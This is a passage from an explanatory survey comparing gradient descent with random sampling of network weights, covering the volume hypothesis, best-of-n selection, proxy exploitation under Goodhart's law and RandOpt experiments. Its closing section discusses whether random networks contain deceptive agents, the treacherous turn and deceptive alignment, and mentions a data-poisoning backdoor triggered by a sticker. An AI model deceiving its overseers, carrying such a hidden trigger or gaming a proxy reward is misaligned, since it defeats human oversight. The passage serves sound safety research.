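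So in this setting the volume hypothesis fails. Networks as good as the ones SGD finds must occupy a small part of the volume that fits the data, or guess and check would have found them more often. But 83% is far above the 50% expected from chance, so random networks that fit 16 images do generalize to new images of the two digits.

Teney, Nicolicioiu and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Redshift*, attribute that success to the architecture. Almost all random networks of the usual kinds compute simple functions, and a simple function that fits the training data often fits new data too. They reproduced the guess-and-check results with a different loss function, but not with an architecture they had designed to lack this bias toward simple functions.

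### Width and depth pull in opposite directions

Peleg and Hein then varied the width and depth of their networks. Wider networks did better when trained by SGD, while random networks of different widths did about equally well. Deeper networks did worse under both methods. Peleg and Hein concluded that the benefit of width comes from SGD, and that the harm from depth in these small experiments comes from the architecture.

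Alexander and colleagues proved a related contrast for matrix factorisation, a simple model that theorists often use in place of a neural network. The model multiplies several weight matrices, with or without a non-linear function between them. The result must match some measurements of a hidden matrix and predict other measurements not used in the fitting. The hidden matrix has low rank, so each of its rows is a combination of the same few patterns.

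Suppose the first row of a 2 × 2 matrix is 2, 1 and the second row starts with 1, but the last entry is missing. If the rows are multiples of each other (rank one), the missing entry must be 0.5. A product of two weight matrices with a single neuron between them always has rank one, so guess and check with this network gets the missing entry right.

With k neurons between the two matrices, each entry of the product is a sum of k random terms:

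wᵢⱼ = (1/√k) × (aᵢ₁b₁ⱼ + … + aᵢₖbₖⱼ)

As k grows, the entries become independent Gaussian numbers. In a rank-one matrix, w₁₁w₂₂ always equals w₁₂w₂₁. In the random product, if the weights are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, the correlation between these two quantities is exactly 1/k. At width 1,000, three known entries therefore give almost no information about the fourth, and guess and check returns a random number with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. This is the intuition behind the width theorem, which states that as the network widens, the performance of guess and check falls to that of a network chosen without using the data.

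Depth has the opposite effect. Every random matrix stretches some directions more than others, and multiplying many together compounds the difference. For 2 × 2 Gaussian matrices, each additional factor typically halves the smaller stretch relative to the larger, so after ten factors the ratio is about one in a thousand. The product is then almost rank one, and a draw that matches the three known entries will usually put the fourth close to 0.5. Alexander and colleagues prove that guess and check improves with depth in this way, and they found the same contrast between wide and deep networks in experiments.

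Gradient descent can avoid the damage from width because it doesn't draw its solution from the typical wide products. When it starts from small weights, the strongest patterns grow first, as in the competition between features described earlier, so the solution can stay close to low rank even with many spare neurons. Alexander and colleagues describe their width result as the first case where guess and check is provably worse than gradient descent.

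The depth theorem is consistent with Peleg and Hein's finding that depth does harm. Random deep products are strongly biased toward low rank, which helps when the hidden matrix has low rank but could hurt a classifier whose task doesn't match that bias.

### A guarantee for random ReLU networks

Matrix factorisation might exaggerate the harm from width. In *Deep lifts*, Madhow and Wang (2026) prove a positive result for ordinary ReLU networks if a much smaller network could explain the data. An earlier proof, in *How Uniform Random Weights Induce Non-uniform Bias*, restricted each weight to a limited set of values, but Madhow and Wang allow any value between −M and M. They pick uniformly among the weight settings that fit the training data to within a small tolerance.

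Their argument compares volumes of parameter space. Suppose a network with w neurons in each of d layers fits the data, and the network being sampled has W neurons in each of D layers. In the large network, w neurons per layer can imitate the small one. The others stay silent if their biases are strongly negative and their connections from the imitating neurons are weak. A silent neuron outputs zero, so its outgoing weights can take any value. With w = 10 and W = 1,000, there are a million connections between two layers, and 990,000 of them leave silent neurons. Only the remaining 10,000 are constrained, so a single small network corresponds to an enormous volume of large ones.

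A network that is wrong on a share t of all inputs fits n random training examples with probability of at most exp(−tn), so bad networks become rarer as the training set grows. Eventually the imitators outweigh them. Ignoring logarithms and constants, the error of a random fitting network is with high probability at most about

w × d × W × D / n

The large network has about W²D weights, so when w and d are small, the bound is far lower than the number of weights would suggest. The factor d appears because small errors in the imitating weights can compound from layer to layer.

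The bound still grows with W, so it gives no guarantee for a very wide network trained on a fixed number of examples, the setting in which Alexander and colleagues found that guess and check fails. The theorem also allows for some wrong labels, but if a share ε of the labels is wrong, the bound on the error is at least about W × ε. With 1% wrong labels and a width of 1,000, the bound is uninformative because it exceeds 100%.

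Madhow and Wang call their procedure the "dumbest possible" learning rule and accept that nobody could run it. The distance between needing few examples and needing few draws can be huge, as a standard argument that Pakman and colleagues describe makes clear. Suppose a random network computes the target function with probability p. Guess and check then tries at most about 1/p networks before it stops. For a network with error above t to get through by luck, it must be among those 1/p candidates and also fit n examples, so the chance of this is at most about

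(1/p) × exp(−tn)

If p is 10⁻³⁰ and t is 5%, about 1,500 examples bring this chance below 1%. The search could still take 10³⁰ draws, because the number of draws grows with 1/p, while the number of examples grows only with the logarithm of 1/p.

Pakman and colleagues also regard the volume hypothesis as a consequence of the preference for simple functions, and object to treating it as a separate explanation. Whether a network generalises depends on the task, so no part of weight space is good for every task. If random networks rarely compute the true function, most of the volume that fits a small training set will generalise badly.

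### Counting networks instead of drawing them

Pakman and colleagues wanted to know how random sampling would perform on training sets too large for it to be feasible. They used networks with between 76,000 and 152,000 weights, each either −1 or 1, so the number of possible networks is finite. They aimed to estimate g(A, Q), the number of networks with training accuracy A and test accuracy Q. Among networks with perfect training accuracy, the Q with the highest count is the test accuracy that guess and check would almost certainly give.

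The Wang–Landau algorithm, which comes from statistical physics, estimates these counts with a random walk:

- Flip a few weights of the current network, here between three and nine, and measure the new accuracies.
- Accept the change with probability g(old)/g(new), or always if this ratio is above 1, using the current estimates of g.
- Multiply the estimate for wherever the walk now stands by a factor above 1, which makes the walk less likely to return there.

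Common accuracies soon get high estimates, which pushes the walk towards rare ones. Once the walk visits every combination about equally often, the estimates are roughly right up to a constant. The algorithm then shrinks the factor and repeats to get more precision. The walk can reach networks with perfect training accuracy that independent draws would never hit, but the largest runs took 645 hours, and the researchers had to restrict the search to narrow ranges of accuracy.

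They compared the results with those of gradient descent on the same kind of network, using a method that stores continuous weights but applies only their signs. The table shows test accuracy for the smallest of the three architectures, trained on all ten classes with the full training set in every step. The last column is the error of random sampling divided by the error of gradient descent.

| Dataset | Training images | Random sampling | Gradient descent | Gap in points | Ratio of errors |
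|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 30 | 28.5% | 58.7% | 30.2 | 1.7 |
| MNIST | 300 | 66.6% | 83.2% | 16.6 | 2.0 |
| MNIST | 600 | 75.0% | 88.5% | 13.5 | 2.2 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 30 | 31.7% | 58.8% | 27.1 | 1.7 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 300 | 62.1% | 76.5% | 14.4 | 1.6 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 600 | 67.3% | 76.4% | 9.1 | 1.4 |

Across three architectures, two datasets and two versions of gradient training (full-set and small-batch), all twelve gaps shrank between 30 and 300 images. Between 300 and 600 images, eight shrank further and four grew. Three of those four grew by about a point or less, but the gap for the deeper network on MNIST with full-set training rose from 8.3 to 12.6 points. The general shrinking of the gaps with more images could explain why earlier studies disagreed. Peleg and Hein used at most 32 images and found a large advantage for SGD. According to Pakman and colleagues, a 2026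 study by Yang, Zhang and colleagues used much larger training sets and a related method of estimating volume. In many of their models, the typical network that fitted the data did as well as one trained by SGD, or better, although in one case this no longer held when the network was wide enough.

The reconciliation is plausible but incomplete. At 600 images, gradient descent was still ahead in every comparison, by 5 to 14 percentage points. A gap in percentage points also tends to narrow anyway as both methods approach 100% accuracy. On MNIST, the ratio of errors in the table rises with training set size, so gradient descent's advantage grew by that measure. On Fashion-MNIST, the advantage shrank by both measures.

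In the experiments by Pakman and colleagues, doubling the width of the hidden layer usually made random sampling slightly more accurate. Peleg and Hein had not seen this effect, and it runs against the theorem for matrix factorisation. Pakman and colleagues attribute such differences to the particular networks and datasets. The weights in their networks can also take only two values, so the results may not carry over to ordinary networks.

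### The odds of drawing a trained language model

Scherlis and Belrose (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, estimated how many random draws the search would need for a real language model. They used Pythia 31M, a small, openly available model with about 31 million weights, and estimated the probability that a random draw from its initialisation would behave almost identically to the trained model.

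Their method treats the trained weights as a point and measures how far one can move from it before the model's predictions change noticeably. They pick a random direction and search for the distance at which the average difference in predictions reaches a small threshold. (The measure is KL divergence, and the threshold is 0.01 nats.) If r is this distance and n is the number of weights, the volume of the region is

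volume = (volume of a unit ball in n dimensions) × (average of rⁿ over all directions)

Weighting each part of the region by its probability under the initial distribution gives the "local volume," which is about 1 in 10 to the power 360,000,000.

The true probability is likely higher than the estimate, because in a space with millions of dimensions, most of a region's volume can lie along rare directions that a random sample misses. Take an ellipsoid in a million dimensions with radius 1 along half its axes and 0.1 along the rest. In a random direction, the distance from the center to the surface is almost always about 0.14, but a ball with the same volume as the ellipsoid has radius 0.32. Volume scales with the millionth power of the radius, so using 0.14 underestimates the volume by about 350,000 orders of magnitude. Scherlis and Belrose reduced this error by using the gradient statistics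 that training software already keeps to identify flat directions and sample them more often. This raised the estimate, but they don't know how far it still is from the true value.

The figure's scale is also questionable, because it works out to about 39 bits per weight, more than the 32 bits that computers commonly use to store one. Either the estimate is still far too low, or the trained weights lie well outside the usual range of the initial draw, or both.

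The number also covers just the models near one particular set of weights that make nearly the same predictions, whereas guess and check could stop at any model that fits the text equally well. Some of those are the same model with its neurons reordered, but they improve the odds very little, because 1,000 neurons can be arranged in about 10²⁵⁶⁸ ways, a tiny factor next to 10 to the power 360,000,000. Nobody has counted the solutions that differ in more than the order of their neurons.

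None of these corrections seems likely to make the search feasible. A computer that had tested a billion billion networks every second since the Big Bang would have tried fewer than 10³⁶. Even if the real exponent were a thousand times smaller than the estimate, it would still be 360,000. Gradient descent may resemble random sampling in some ways, but it reaches such models by using information that independent draws ignore.

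### Whether volume still predicts the outcome

Drawing weights at random could tend to find the same solutions as SGD, even though the search is impossible in practice. Scherlis and Belrose tested one prediction of this idea on an image classifier with 3.4 million weights. They trained one copy normally on CIFAR-10 and "poisoned" another by training it to fit the training images but do badly on a set of held-out images. The poisoned network generalised worse and ended with the smaller local volume, as the volume hypothesis predicts. For much of training, however, it had the larger volume. Its volume fell below the normal network's only at around step 30,000, when it began to overfit strongly.

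They think the strictest version of the hypothesis, that training draws exact samples from the Bayesian posterior, is probably false. For example, suppose a bowl-shaped loss has four times as much curvature in one direction as in another. A posterior determined by the loss alone would have four times the variance in the shallow direction. Gradient flow instead shrinks the spread exponentially in each direction, at a rate set by the curvature. If the curvatures are 1 and 4 and both directions start with equal variance, then after one unit of time the variance in the shallow direction is about 400 times that in the steep one, and the ratio keeps growing.

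Scherlis and Belrose therefore favour a weaker version, in which the chance that training ends in a given low-loss region is proportional to that region's volume under the initial distribution, even if the weights inside the region don't follow the posterior. The poisoned networks are consistent with this but don't test it directly, because the researchers deliberately trained one network to be bad and never measured how often ordinary training would have ended in the same region. Scherlis and Belrose suggest measuring the volume of the starting weights from which training leads to a given behaviour, and comparing it with the volume of the region where training ends. The first volume would almost exactly equal the probability that SGD produces the behaviour.

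## Picking the best of n candidates instead of following the gradient

Drawing whole networks from the initialisation ignores the results of earlier draws. A more practical random search starts from the current weights, tries n small random changes and keeps the one that scores highest. Over many repetitions, this search moves in roughly the same direction as gradient descent, but it needs much more computation.

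### One round of local selection

Suppose a network has d weights, and let g be the gradient of its score, so that following g raises the score. Each candidate adds to every weight a random number from a bell curve with standard deviation σ. If σ is small, the score changes by about σ(g · ε), where ε is a list of d standard normal numbers. The candidates' scores therefore follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ|g|, where |g| is the length of the gradient. On average, the best of n candidates gains

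σ|g| × (expected largest of n standard normal numbers)

A typical candidate lies at a distance of σ√d from the starting weights. A gradient step of the same length goes entirely in the best direction and gains

σ|g| × √d

For a network with 1,000 weights, √d is 31.6:

| Candidates | Expected largest of n | Gain as a share of the gradient step's |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 | 5% |
| 100 | 2.51 | 8% |
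| 1,000 | 3.24 | 10% |
| 1,000,000 | 4.86 | 15% |

The expected largest value grows roughly as √(2 ln n), so matching the gradient step takes about e^(d/2) candidates, or about 10²¹⁷ here. In the nine-weight network, however, √d is only 3, and the best of 1,000 small changes would slightly beat the gradient step because some random changes are longer than average. With a billion weights, the best of 1,000 would gain about a ten-thousandth as much as the gradient step. Evaluating those 1,000 candidates would also take far more computation, since computing a gradient takes about as much work as evaluating three.

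### Many rounds and evolution strategies

With 1,000 weights and 1,000 candidates, the winner moves only 3.2σ along the gradient. Nearly all of its movement is sideways, in random directions. Over many rounds, however, selection drifts along the gradient without calculating it, because the movements along the gradient add up while the sideways ones partly cancel. If the gradient stays the same, T rounds move the weights about 3.2σ × T along it and 31.6σ × √T sideways. These distances are about equal after 100 rounds, and after 10,000 the movement along the gradient is ten times as large.

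Keeping only the winner throws away most of the information in the scores. Evolution strategies, a family of training methods that need no gradients, use all of them. MIT's *Iterative RandOpt* (2026) gives the update as

θ ← θ + (α/(nσ)) × (F₁ε₁ + … + Fₙεₙ)

where Fᵢ is the score of candidate i and α is the step size. For small σ, the average of this update over all possible draws is αg, which is exactly a gradient step. Any one update also contains random error. With 1,000 candidates and 1,000 weights, and with the average score subtracted from each Fᵢ, a step in the estimated direction gains about 71% as much as a gradient step of the same length. Keeping only the best candidate gains 10% from the same thousand scores.

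### Measuring selection in bits and nats

On Yudkowsky's measure, keeping the best of n draws provides about log₂ n bits of optimisation, so a thousand draws provide about ten bits. The gradient step above provides about 730 bits, because a random change of the same typical size would match its score about once in 10²¹⁹ tries.

Researchers who study language models more often use the KL divergence between the outcomes before and after selection. For best-of-n, it has a simple formula. Let u be the share of all draws that score below a given candidate. For a single draw, u is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, while for the best of n its density is nuⁿ⁻¹. The divergence is the average of ln(nuⁿ⁻¹) over the selected candidates. Since the average of ln u is −1/n for them,

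KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n

For n = 1,000 this is 5.9 nats, or 8.5 bits (a nat is about 1.44 bits). Drawing until a candidate lands in the top thousandth gives slightly more, 6.9 nats, because the best of a thousand draws doesn't always reach the top thousandth.

### Whether gradient ascent exploits a proxy more

In 2019, Garrabrant asked whether the search method matters when the score is only a proxy. He proposed taking a true function V and an imperfect proxy U, then collecting one set of points by random sampling and another by random sampling followed by gradient ascent on U. An experimenter would then compare V between the two sets, using only points whose U values fall in the same narrow, high band. If the points from gradient ascent have lower V, gradient ascent exploits the proxy's errors more than sampling does.

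Best-of-n and plain sampling must give the same result on this test because both use only the proxy score, so a point they select is typical of points with that score. Gradient ascent also uses the gradient of the proxy, which can lead it to an unusual point with the same score.

In Garrabrant's example, a person approves rocket designs produced by an AI system. He suspected that human approval is a good guide to a design's value when someone samples designs, even many of them, but a bad one when a local search optimises designs for approval. Such a search might find designs that win approval for reasons that have little to do with whether the rocket works.

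Which method does better depends on the shape of the proxy. Suppose points lie on a line 1,000 units long, and the proxy reaches a high score in just two places, a genuine hill and a spike caused by an error:

| | Width with a high proxy score | Width from which gradient ascent arrives | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine hill | 9 | 50 | 10 |
| Error spike | 1 | 950 | 0 |

Sampling until the proxy score is high finds the hill 90% of the time and averages a true value of 9. Gradient ascent finds it 5% of the time and averages 0.5. If the two widths in the third column were swapped, gradient ascent would average 9.5 and beat sampling. Someone replying to Garrabrant expected rockets to resemble the swapped case, because working designs are probably surrounded by many that almost work, while a small change would break a design that happens to spell out a persuasive message to the experimenter.

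Two people who had attended a workshop with Garrabrant ran the experiment. Their true function was a network with three hidden layers of ten neurons, trained for 5,000 steps on 1,023 random data points. They trained it because untrained networks were so smooth that the proxy learned them too easily. The proxy was a network of the same design, trained for 1,000 steps on the true function's values at 50 random points. They sampled a million points, then ran 50 steps of gradient optimisation on the proxy from each. They grouped the sampled and optimised points into narrow bands by proxy score, compared the two sets' true values within each band, and averaged the results over ten repeats.

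At equal proxy scores, the gradient-optimised points fairly consistently had lower true values. The result reversed when the experimenters trained the proxy to match the true function's slopes at the sampled points instead of its values. This makes sense because gradient ascent follows slopes, and a proxy with the right values at 50 points can still slope the wrong way between them. As a check, they took the best of 100 random points by proxy score and got the same true values as with plain sampling, which the theory requires.

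Several people objected that randomly generated functions are a poor model of the problem. If a proxy's error is unrelated to the true goal and equally large everywhere, maximising the proxy is still the best available strategy. Real proxies more often leave out something important. In an often-told story, Soviet factories rewarded for the number of nails they made produced tiny, useless ones. Sampling and gradient ascent could both arrive at tiny nails, because shrinking the nails is the easiest way to make more of them. Another objection was that comparing the two methods at equal scores hides a practical difference, since sampling tends to stop at a plan that people barely approve of, while local search continues to much higher scores.

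Garrabrant's question also applies to training a network, where performance on the training data is the proxy and performance on new data is the true goal. In Peleg and Hein's experiments, networks trained by SGD were more accurate on new images than randomly drawn networks with the same training loss. The toy result therefore doesn't generalise to all uses of gradients.

### Best-of-n and reinforcement learning

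For language models, the proxy is often a reward model, a network trained to predict which answers people prefer. Best-of-n generates n answers and keeps the one the reward model scores highest. Reinforcement learning instead changes the language model's weights so that high-scoring answers become more likely.

In a post on Goodhart's law, OpenAI explains how to measure the effect of best-of-n for many values of n without generating new answers each time. Generate N answers once, rank them by the proxy from 1 (worst) to N (best), and consider every possible group of n. The answer with rank i is the best in its group with probability

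C(i − 1, n − 1) / C(N, n)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. Suppose four answers have true values of 1, 3, 5 and 2, in order from worst to best proxy score. The expected true values are then:

| n | Expected true value of the selected answer |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2.75 |
| 2 | 3.17 |
| 3 | 2.75 |
| 4 | 2.00 |

Mild selection helps because the proxy is mostly right, but strong selection hurts because the proxy's favourite answer is a mistake.

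In settings such as summarisation, OpenAI could typically push reinforcement learning to a KL divergence of about 10 nats before the true objective began to fall. Best-of-n would need about 60,000 samples per question to reach the same divergence, and each further nat would multiply that number by 2.7. But for small amounts of optimisation, best-of-n achieved more per nat than reinforcement learning. Picking the best of 64 answers produces a divergence of only about 3.2 nats, yet it beat reinforcement learning in WebGPT, a model that browses the web to answer questions. OpenAI notes that the best-of-64 version could visit many more websites, which may explain part of its advantage.

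These figures show that the number of nats alone doesn't determine how much the true objective improves. They don't settle Garrabrant's question, because equal divergence is not the same as equal proxy score.

### Random changes to pretrained models

Best-of-n can also select among changes to a model's weights. Gan and Isola (2026), in *Neural Thickets*, tried this on language models pretrained with gradient descent. Their method, RandOpt, makes 5,000 copies of a model and adds a small random number to every weight in each copy, with a standard deviation between 0.001 and 0.003. It scores every copy on 200 training examples and keeps the best 50. Each of the 50 answers every new question, and RandOpt returns the most common answer. The method takes no gradient steps and makes every copy from the original model.

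Gan and Isola compared RandOpt with evolution strategies and with two standard reinforcement learning methods, PPO and GRPO, using the same amount of training computation for each. They tested three sizes of Qwen2.5 (0.5, 1.5 and 3 billion weights), two versions of the 7-billion-weight OLMo 3, and Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights. The seven tasks were four kinds of mathematics, Python programming, ordering the sentences of a story, and classifying chemical reactions. The table shows accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

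| Model | Original | GRPO | Evolution strategies | RandOpt, 50 votes | Evolution strategies, 50 votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 39.9% | 48.4% | 42.6% | 54.1% | 61.2% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 58.8% | 72.1% | 71.7% | 76.4% | 80.4% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 79.8% | 83.2% | 85.8% | 87.1% | 87.9% |
| OLMo 3 7B, instruction-tuned | 82.9% | 87.0% | 87.2% | 89.5% | 90.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 79.8% | 80.2% | 82.4% | 86.7% | 87.5% |

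RandOpt beat the single-answer methods for all five of these models. But it used a vote over 50 answers to each question, and evolution strategies with voting did slightly better than RandOpt. On Countdown, where the task is to find a sum that reaches a target number, RandOpt beat evolution strategies with voting for four of the six models. On chemistry, GRPO beat RandOpt by 8 points with the instruction-tuned OLMo.

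The earlier calculation shows how random changes can work with billions of weights. The expected gain is the standard deviation of the candidates' true scores, σ|g|, times a number that depends only on n and is about 3.7 for 5,000 candidates. If random changes typically shift accuracy by two points, the best of 5,000 should gain about seven points, however many weights there are. But in a model with 7 billion weights, a gradient step could achieve the same first-order gain by moving the weights about 1/23,000 as far.

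### When good changes are common

Gan and Isola also measured how often a random change helps, using a larger standard deviation of 0.005. Among 500 altered copies of the smallest Qwen2.5 model, none matched the original on GSM8K and 8% did on Countdown. For the version with 32 billion weights, 64% matched the original on GSM8K and 60% did on Countdown.

The gradient alone can't explain these numbers, because if the score were linear in the weights, every helpful change would have an equally harmful opposite, and half of all changes would help. A share near zero means that the small model is near a local peak, where almost any change of this size lowers the score. A share above half means that the large model is in a slight valley for that task, where the score rises in most directions. Pretraining optimises an average over many kinds of text, so it can leave a model short of the peak on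 any particular task. Changes that improved one task often made others worse.

A small experiment suggests that gradient descent creates these nearby solutions, so selection works only after training. Gan and Isola trained a network to predict how curves continue, then made 1,000 random changes to its weights. After training on a mixture of waves, lines and other shapes, the altered networks continued the same curve in many ways, some of them correct. After training on straight lines alone, the network already continued lines correctly and the changes added nothing. Without training, none of the changes produced a good prediction. On language tasks, RandOpt's scores stayed near zero when it started from untrained weights, and it failed to improve the smallest version of GPT-2, which has 0.1 billion weights.

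### How much of the gain comes from voting

A majority vote can improve accuracy without improving any single model. If a model gives the right answer to a question 40% of the time and each of four wrong answers 15% of the time, the most common of 50 answers is right more than 95% of the time.

Cendra, Ezzerg and colleagues (2026), in *Can Bayesian Optimization Efficiently Find a Strong Single Expert in Neural Thickets?*, quote RandOpt's results for the 1.5-billion-weight Qwen2.5 with a single selected copy, which scored 67.9% on GSM8K and 48.5% on MATH-500, a set of competition problems. Fifty copies voting scored 76.4% and 59.7%, and the original model scored 58.8% and 43.2%. Voting therefore accounted for about 48% of the 50 copies' gain over the original model on GSM8K and 68% on MATH-500.

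Some of the remaining gain was superficial. Gan and Isola found that, with the 3-billion-weight Qwen2.5, 19.0 points of RandOpt's accuracy on GSM8K came from questions the original model had answered correctly but in the wrong format. Another 12.3 points came from questions it had got wrong.

Dufour, Gardès and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations*, reproduced the gains and tested whether they required changing the weights. Before a language model chooses each word or word fragment, it gives every option a score. They left the model unchanged and added a fixed list of random numbers to these scores, using a different list for each copy, so that each copy scored words slightly differently. They selected and voted as before. They also tried voting among 50 random answers from the original model, with no selection. The table gives their results for the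 instruction-tuned OLMo 3.

| Task | Original | Random weights, 5,000 copies | Random word preferences, 1,000 copies | Plain voting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown | 66.6% | 91.7% | 90.7% | 92.1% |
| GSM8K | 87.5% | 89.8% | 91.9% | 89.4% |
| MATH-500 | 63.3% | 80.7% | 81.3% | 77.7% |
| Olympiad problems | 38.0% | 48.3% | 52.5% | 49.8% |
| Python programming | 64.3% | 76.1% | 73.2% | 74.4% |
| Story order | 65.2% | 65.6% | 65.8% | 65.3% |
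| Chemistry | 28.6% | 42.6% | 42.7% | 36.3% |

Random word preferences did about as well as random weights, even with a fifth as many copies. When both methods used 5,000 copies, the difference was within statistical noise for 22 of 28 combinations of model and task. Plain voting also produced most of the gain on every task where the gain was substantial, except chemistry. Gan and Isola found that plain voting raised the same model's Countdown accuracy by only 2 points, whereas Dufour and colleagues measured a rise of about 25. RandOpt's apparent lead over plain voting therefore depended heavily on how well the voting was set up.

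Selection still helped weaker models. On Countdown, the 1.5-billion-weight Qwen2.5 reached 34.3% with plain voting at its best setting and 37.4% with selected random weights. Selection can help only if a copy keeps the same random change from one question to the next. Ordinary random answers use fresh randomness each time, so a good score on the 200 selection examples does not predict whether the next answer will be correct.

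If small weight changes affect the word scores mainly to first order, that would explain why the two methods are similar. Dufour and colleagues tested this by comparing altered OLMo models with linear approximations, much like the linearised networks described earlier. When the weight changes had a standard deviation of 0.001, the approximation reproduced 90% of the changes in which word the model chose. At 0.004 it reproduced 47%, and at 0.006 it reproduced 25%. Gan and Isola measured how common good changes are at 0.005, where this explanation is already poor. Dufour and colleagues accept that there may be useful structure near the pretrained weights, but their results show that RandOpt's gains don't require it.

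### Harder selection on a small test

Performance on the 200 selection examples is a proxy for performance on new questions. If 5,000 models each had a 60% chance of getting any question right, independently of one another, the best of them would score about 73% on the 200 questions by luck.

Cendra and colleagues observed this kind of inflation when they replaced random search with Bayesian optimisation, which uses the scores so far to decide which change to try next. They restricted the search to 64 random directions in weight space. With 200 candidates, the method generally matched or beat RandOpt with 1,000 when each kept a single copy. On MATH-500, however, its single copy did slightly worse on new questions than the original model. These are the MATH-500 results for the 1.5-billion-weight Qwen2.5:

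| Method | Score on selection examples | New questions, one copy | New questions, 20 copies voting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 58.0% | 41.0% | not given |
| Random search in 64 directions, 200 candidates | 61.8% | 42.2% | 52.2% |
| RandOpt, 200 candidates | 61.8% | 41.8% | 52.5% |
| RandOpt, 1,000 candidates | 63.3% | 39.8% | 53.6% |
| Bayesian optimisation, 200 candidates | 63.8% | 40.4% | 52.0% |

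With a single copy of the model and no voting, the two searches with the highest selection scores did worst on new questions, and no search clearly beat the original model. The differences between methods are small compared with the variation between runs. RandOpt with 1,000 candidates and Bayesian optimisation reached nearly the same selection score and did about equally well on new questions, so in this case the more sophisticated search didn't exploit the selection score more than random selection did.

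In one GSM8K run, the selection score and accuracy on new questions rose together until the selection score reached about 80%. The selection score then climbed to 88%, while accuracy on new questions stayed at about 68%. Using 1,000 selection examples instead of 200 improved the results.

In *Auditing Neural Thickets with Low-Rank Routes*, Lžičař also searched for good changes among a small number of directions, using a 7-billion-weight version of Qwen2.5 on Countdown. This restricted search beat a wider one on two of four problem sets and lost on the other two, so good changes may be common but not easy to identify in advance.

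### Selection followed by training

Gan and Isola also tried to avoid running 50 copies. They used gradient descent to train one model on the selected copies' answers, a process called distillation. For the 1.5-billion-weight Qwen2.5, the distilled model reached 74.9% on GSM8K, close to the 76.4% that the copies reached by voting.

In a later version, they started another round of random changes from the distilled model and repeated the cycle. After four rounds, according to MIT, a single OLMo 3 model reached 92.9% on GSM8K, while evolution strategies levelled off just below 89% with the same amount of computation. As in the local calculation, selection achieved more when each round built on the last. But the method is no longer gradient-free, because gradient descent trains the single model in every round.

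Ordinary fine-tuning may also rely largely on abilities the model already has. In *On Potentiality and Actuality of Foundation Models*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) adapted 18 language models to 17 tasks by adding a learned vector to each layer's activations. This raised average accuracy from 62.0% to 74.6%, the same gain as LoRA, a common fine-tuning method that trains far more parameters. Because the added vectors are the same for every input, any difference between the model's answers to two questions has to come from computations the original model could already perform.

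This description did not fit everything the models learned. Gröger and colleagues also used LoRA to teach them arbitrary rules, such as a letter cipher, which the models could learn only from the new examples. When the researchers kept only the part of LoRA's change that was the same for every input, the models retained 74% of their improvement on these rules, compared with 92% on simple operations they could already do, such as repeating the last word of a text.

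## Whether unwanted behaviour could be present from the start

If training selects from options that exist at initialisation, some of those options might be harmful. In *Gradations of Inner Alignment Obstacles* (2021), Abram Demski, an AI alignment researcher, wrote that some versions of the lottery ticket hypothesis seem to imply that random networks "already contain deceptive agents". He had made the argument to discredit one such version, because the conclusion seemed silly to him, but he had since become less sure that it was wrong.

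### What counts as deceptive

Demski often calls a system deceptive if it has information that its outputs don't reveal. For example, GPT-3, an early large language model, tends to continue a misspelt prompt with more misspellings, although it can spell. One commenter replied that OpenAI had trained GPT-3 to predict text, and that misspellings are the right prediction after a misspelt prompt. This broad sense of "deceptive" also covers harmless systems, such as an image classifier, which has far more information about a photograph than the label it outputs.

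The lottery ticket argument relies on a narrower, behavioural concept called the treacherous turn, in which a system appears to do what people want until an opportune moment and then behaves differently. Evan Hubinger, another alignment researcher, uses "deceptive alignment" for a stricter case, in which a model behaves well in training because it has its own goal and expects good behaviour to help it pursue that goal later. A network can make a treacherous turn in Demski's sense without goals or plans.

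### Two training regimes, one starting network

Demski's argument compares the real training regime, T, with an imaginary one, T′:

1. A clever enough designer could construct a T′ that makes the network behave almost exactly as T would on all of T's examples, but badly on certain other inputs.
2. According to the lottery ticket picture, T′ works because the starting network already contains a suitable ticket.
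3. T starts from the same random weights, so the ticket is there at the beginning of T too.
4. The ticket does well on T's examples, so training on T could also find it.

The first step of the argument is sound, because attackers can already make a network misbehave when a chosen trigger is present by poisoning its training data. In one demonstration, researchers trained a classifier for American street signs that mistook stop signs for speed limit signs whenever a special sticker was present.

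Demski was mainly objecting to safety arguments that work like a proof by induction. In such an argument, a researcher assumes that a random network isn't deceptive, shows that no training step introduces deception, and concludes that the trained network isn't deceptive either. The assumption is false if deceptive tickets exist at the start. One commenter suggested that harmless tickets might outnumber the deceptive ones and so determine how the whole network behaves. Demski agreed that this could save the argument if the mathematics worked out, but he wanted its defenders to show that it did.

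Another commenter doubted that a trace of deception would matter, because a poor liar gains nothing by lying. On this view, training would strengthen deception only once the network was fairly good at it. Demski agreed that such a threshold matters, but noted that it would differ between training methods.

### Present under a mask

The second step depends on what a ticket is. In the 2018 hypothesis, a winning ticket is only a subnetwork that is easy to train, so T′ could be what makes it harmful. A commenter compared this to brainwashing someone to turn violent on hearing a code word. Whatever makes the brainwashing possible is already in that person, but the word has no effect until they are brainwashed. Demski agreed that this reading would remove the concern, but he thought it fitted Wentworth's tangent-space version less well.

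The second step is literally true for strong lottery tickets, because a large enough random network contains almost any smaller network under some mask. But the claim is much less alarming if almost any smaller network counts as present. One participant said that a rock also "contains" many deceptive agents if we view it as a giant mixture of computations.

A subnetwork's existence under a mask also doesn't mean that gradient descent will strengthen it, as Wentworth objected about dog detectors in *Updating the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*. A deceptive agent in Hubinger's sense is far more complicated than a dog detector. It needs a long-term goal, a model of the world that includes its own training, and a way of planning that connects the two. The features known to win competitions inside networks are much smaller, such as a single wave in one neuron. The parts of an agent could grow separately,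 but training would then be assembling the agent rather than selecting it.

Martinelli, Brea and Gerstner (2026) object more generally in *The Puzzling Success of Overparameterization*. They argue that the lottery explanation of why large networks succeed is intuitive but misleading, because it treats subnetworks as isolated from the rest of the network and so makes gradient descent look like a parallel search over them. If they are right, even a promising deceptive subnetwork would develop differently inside the full network than it would alone.

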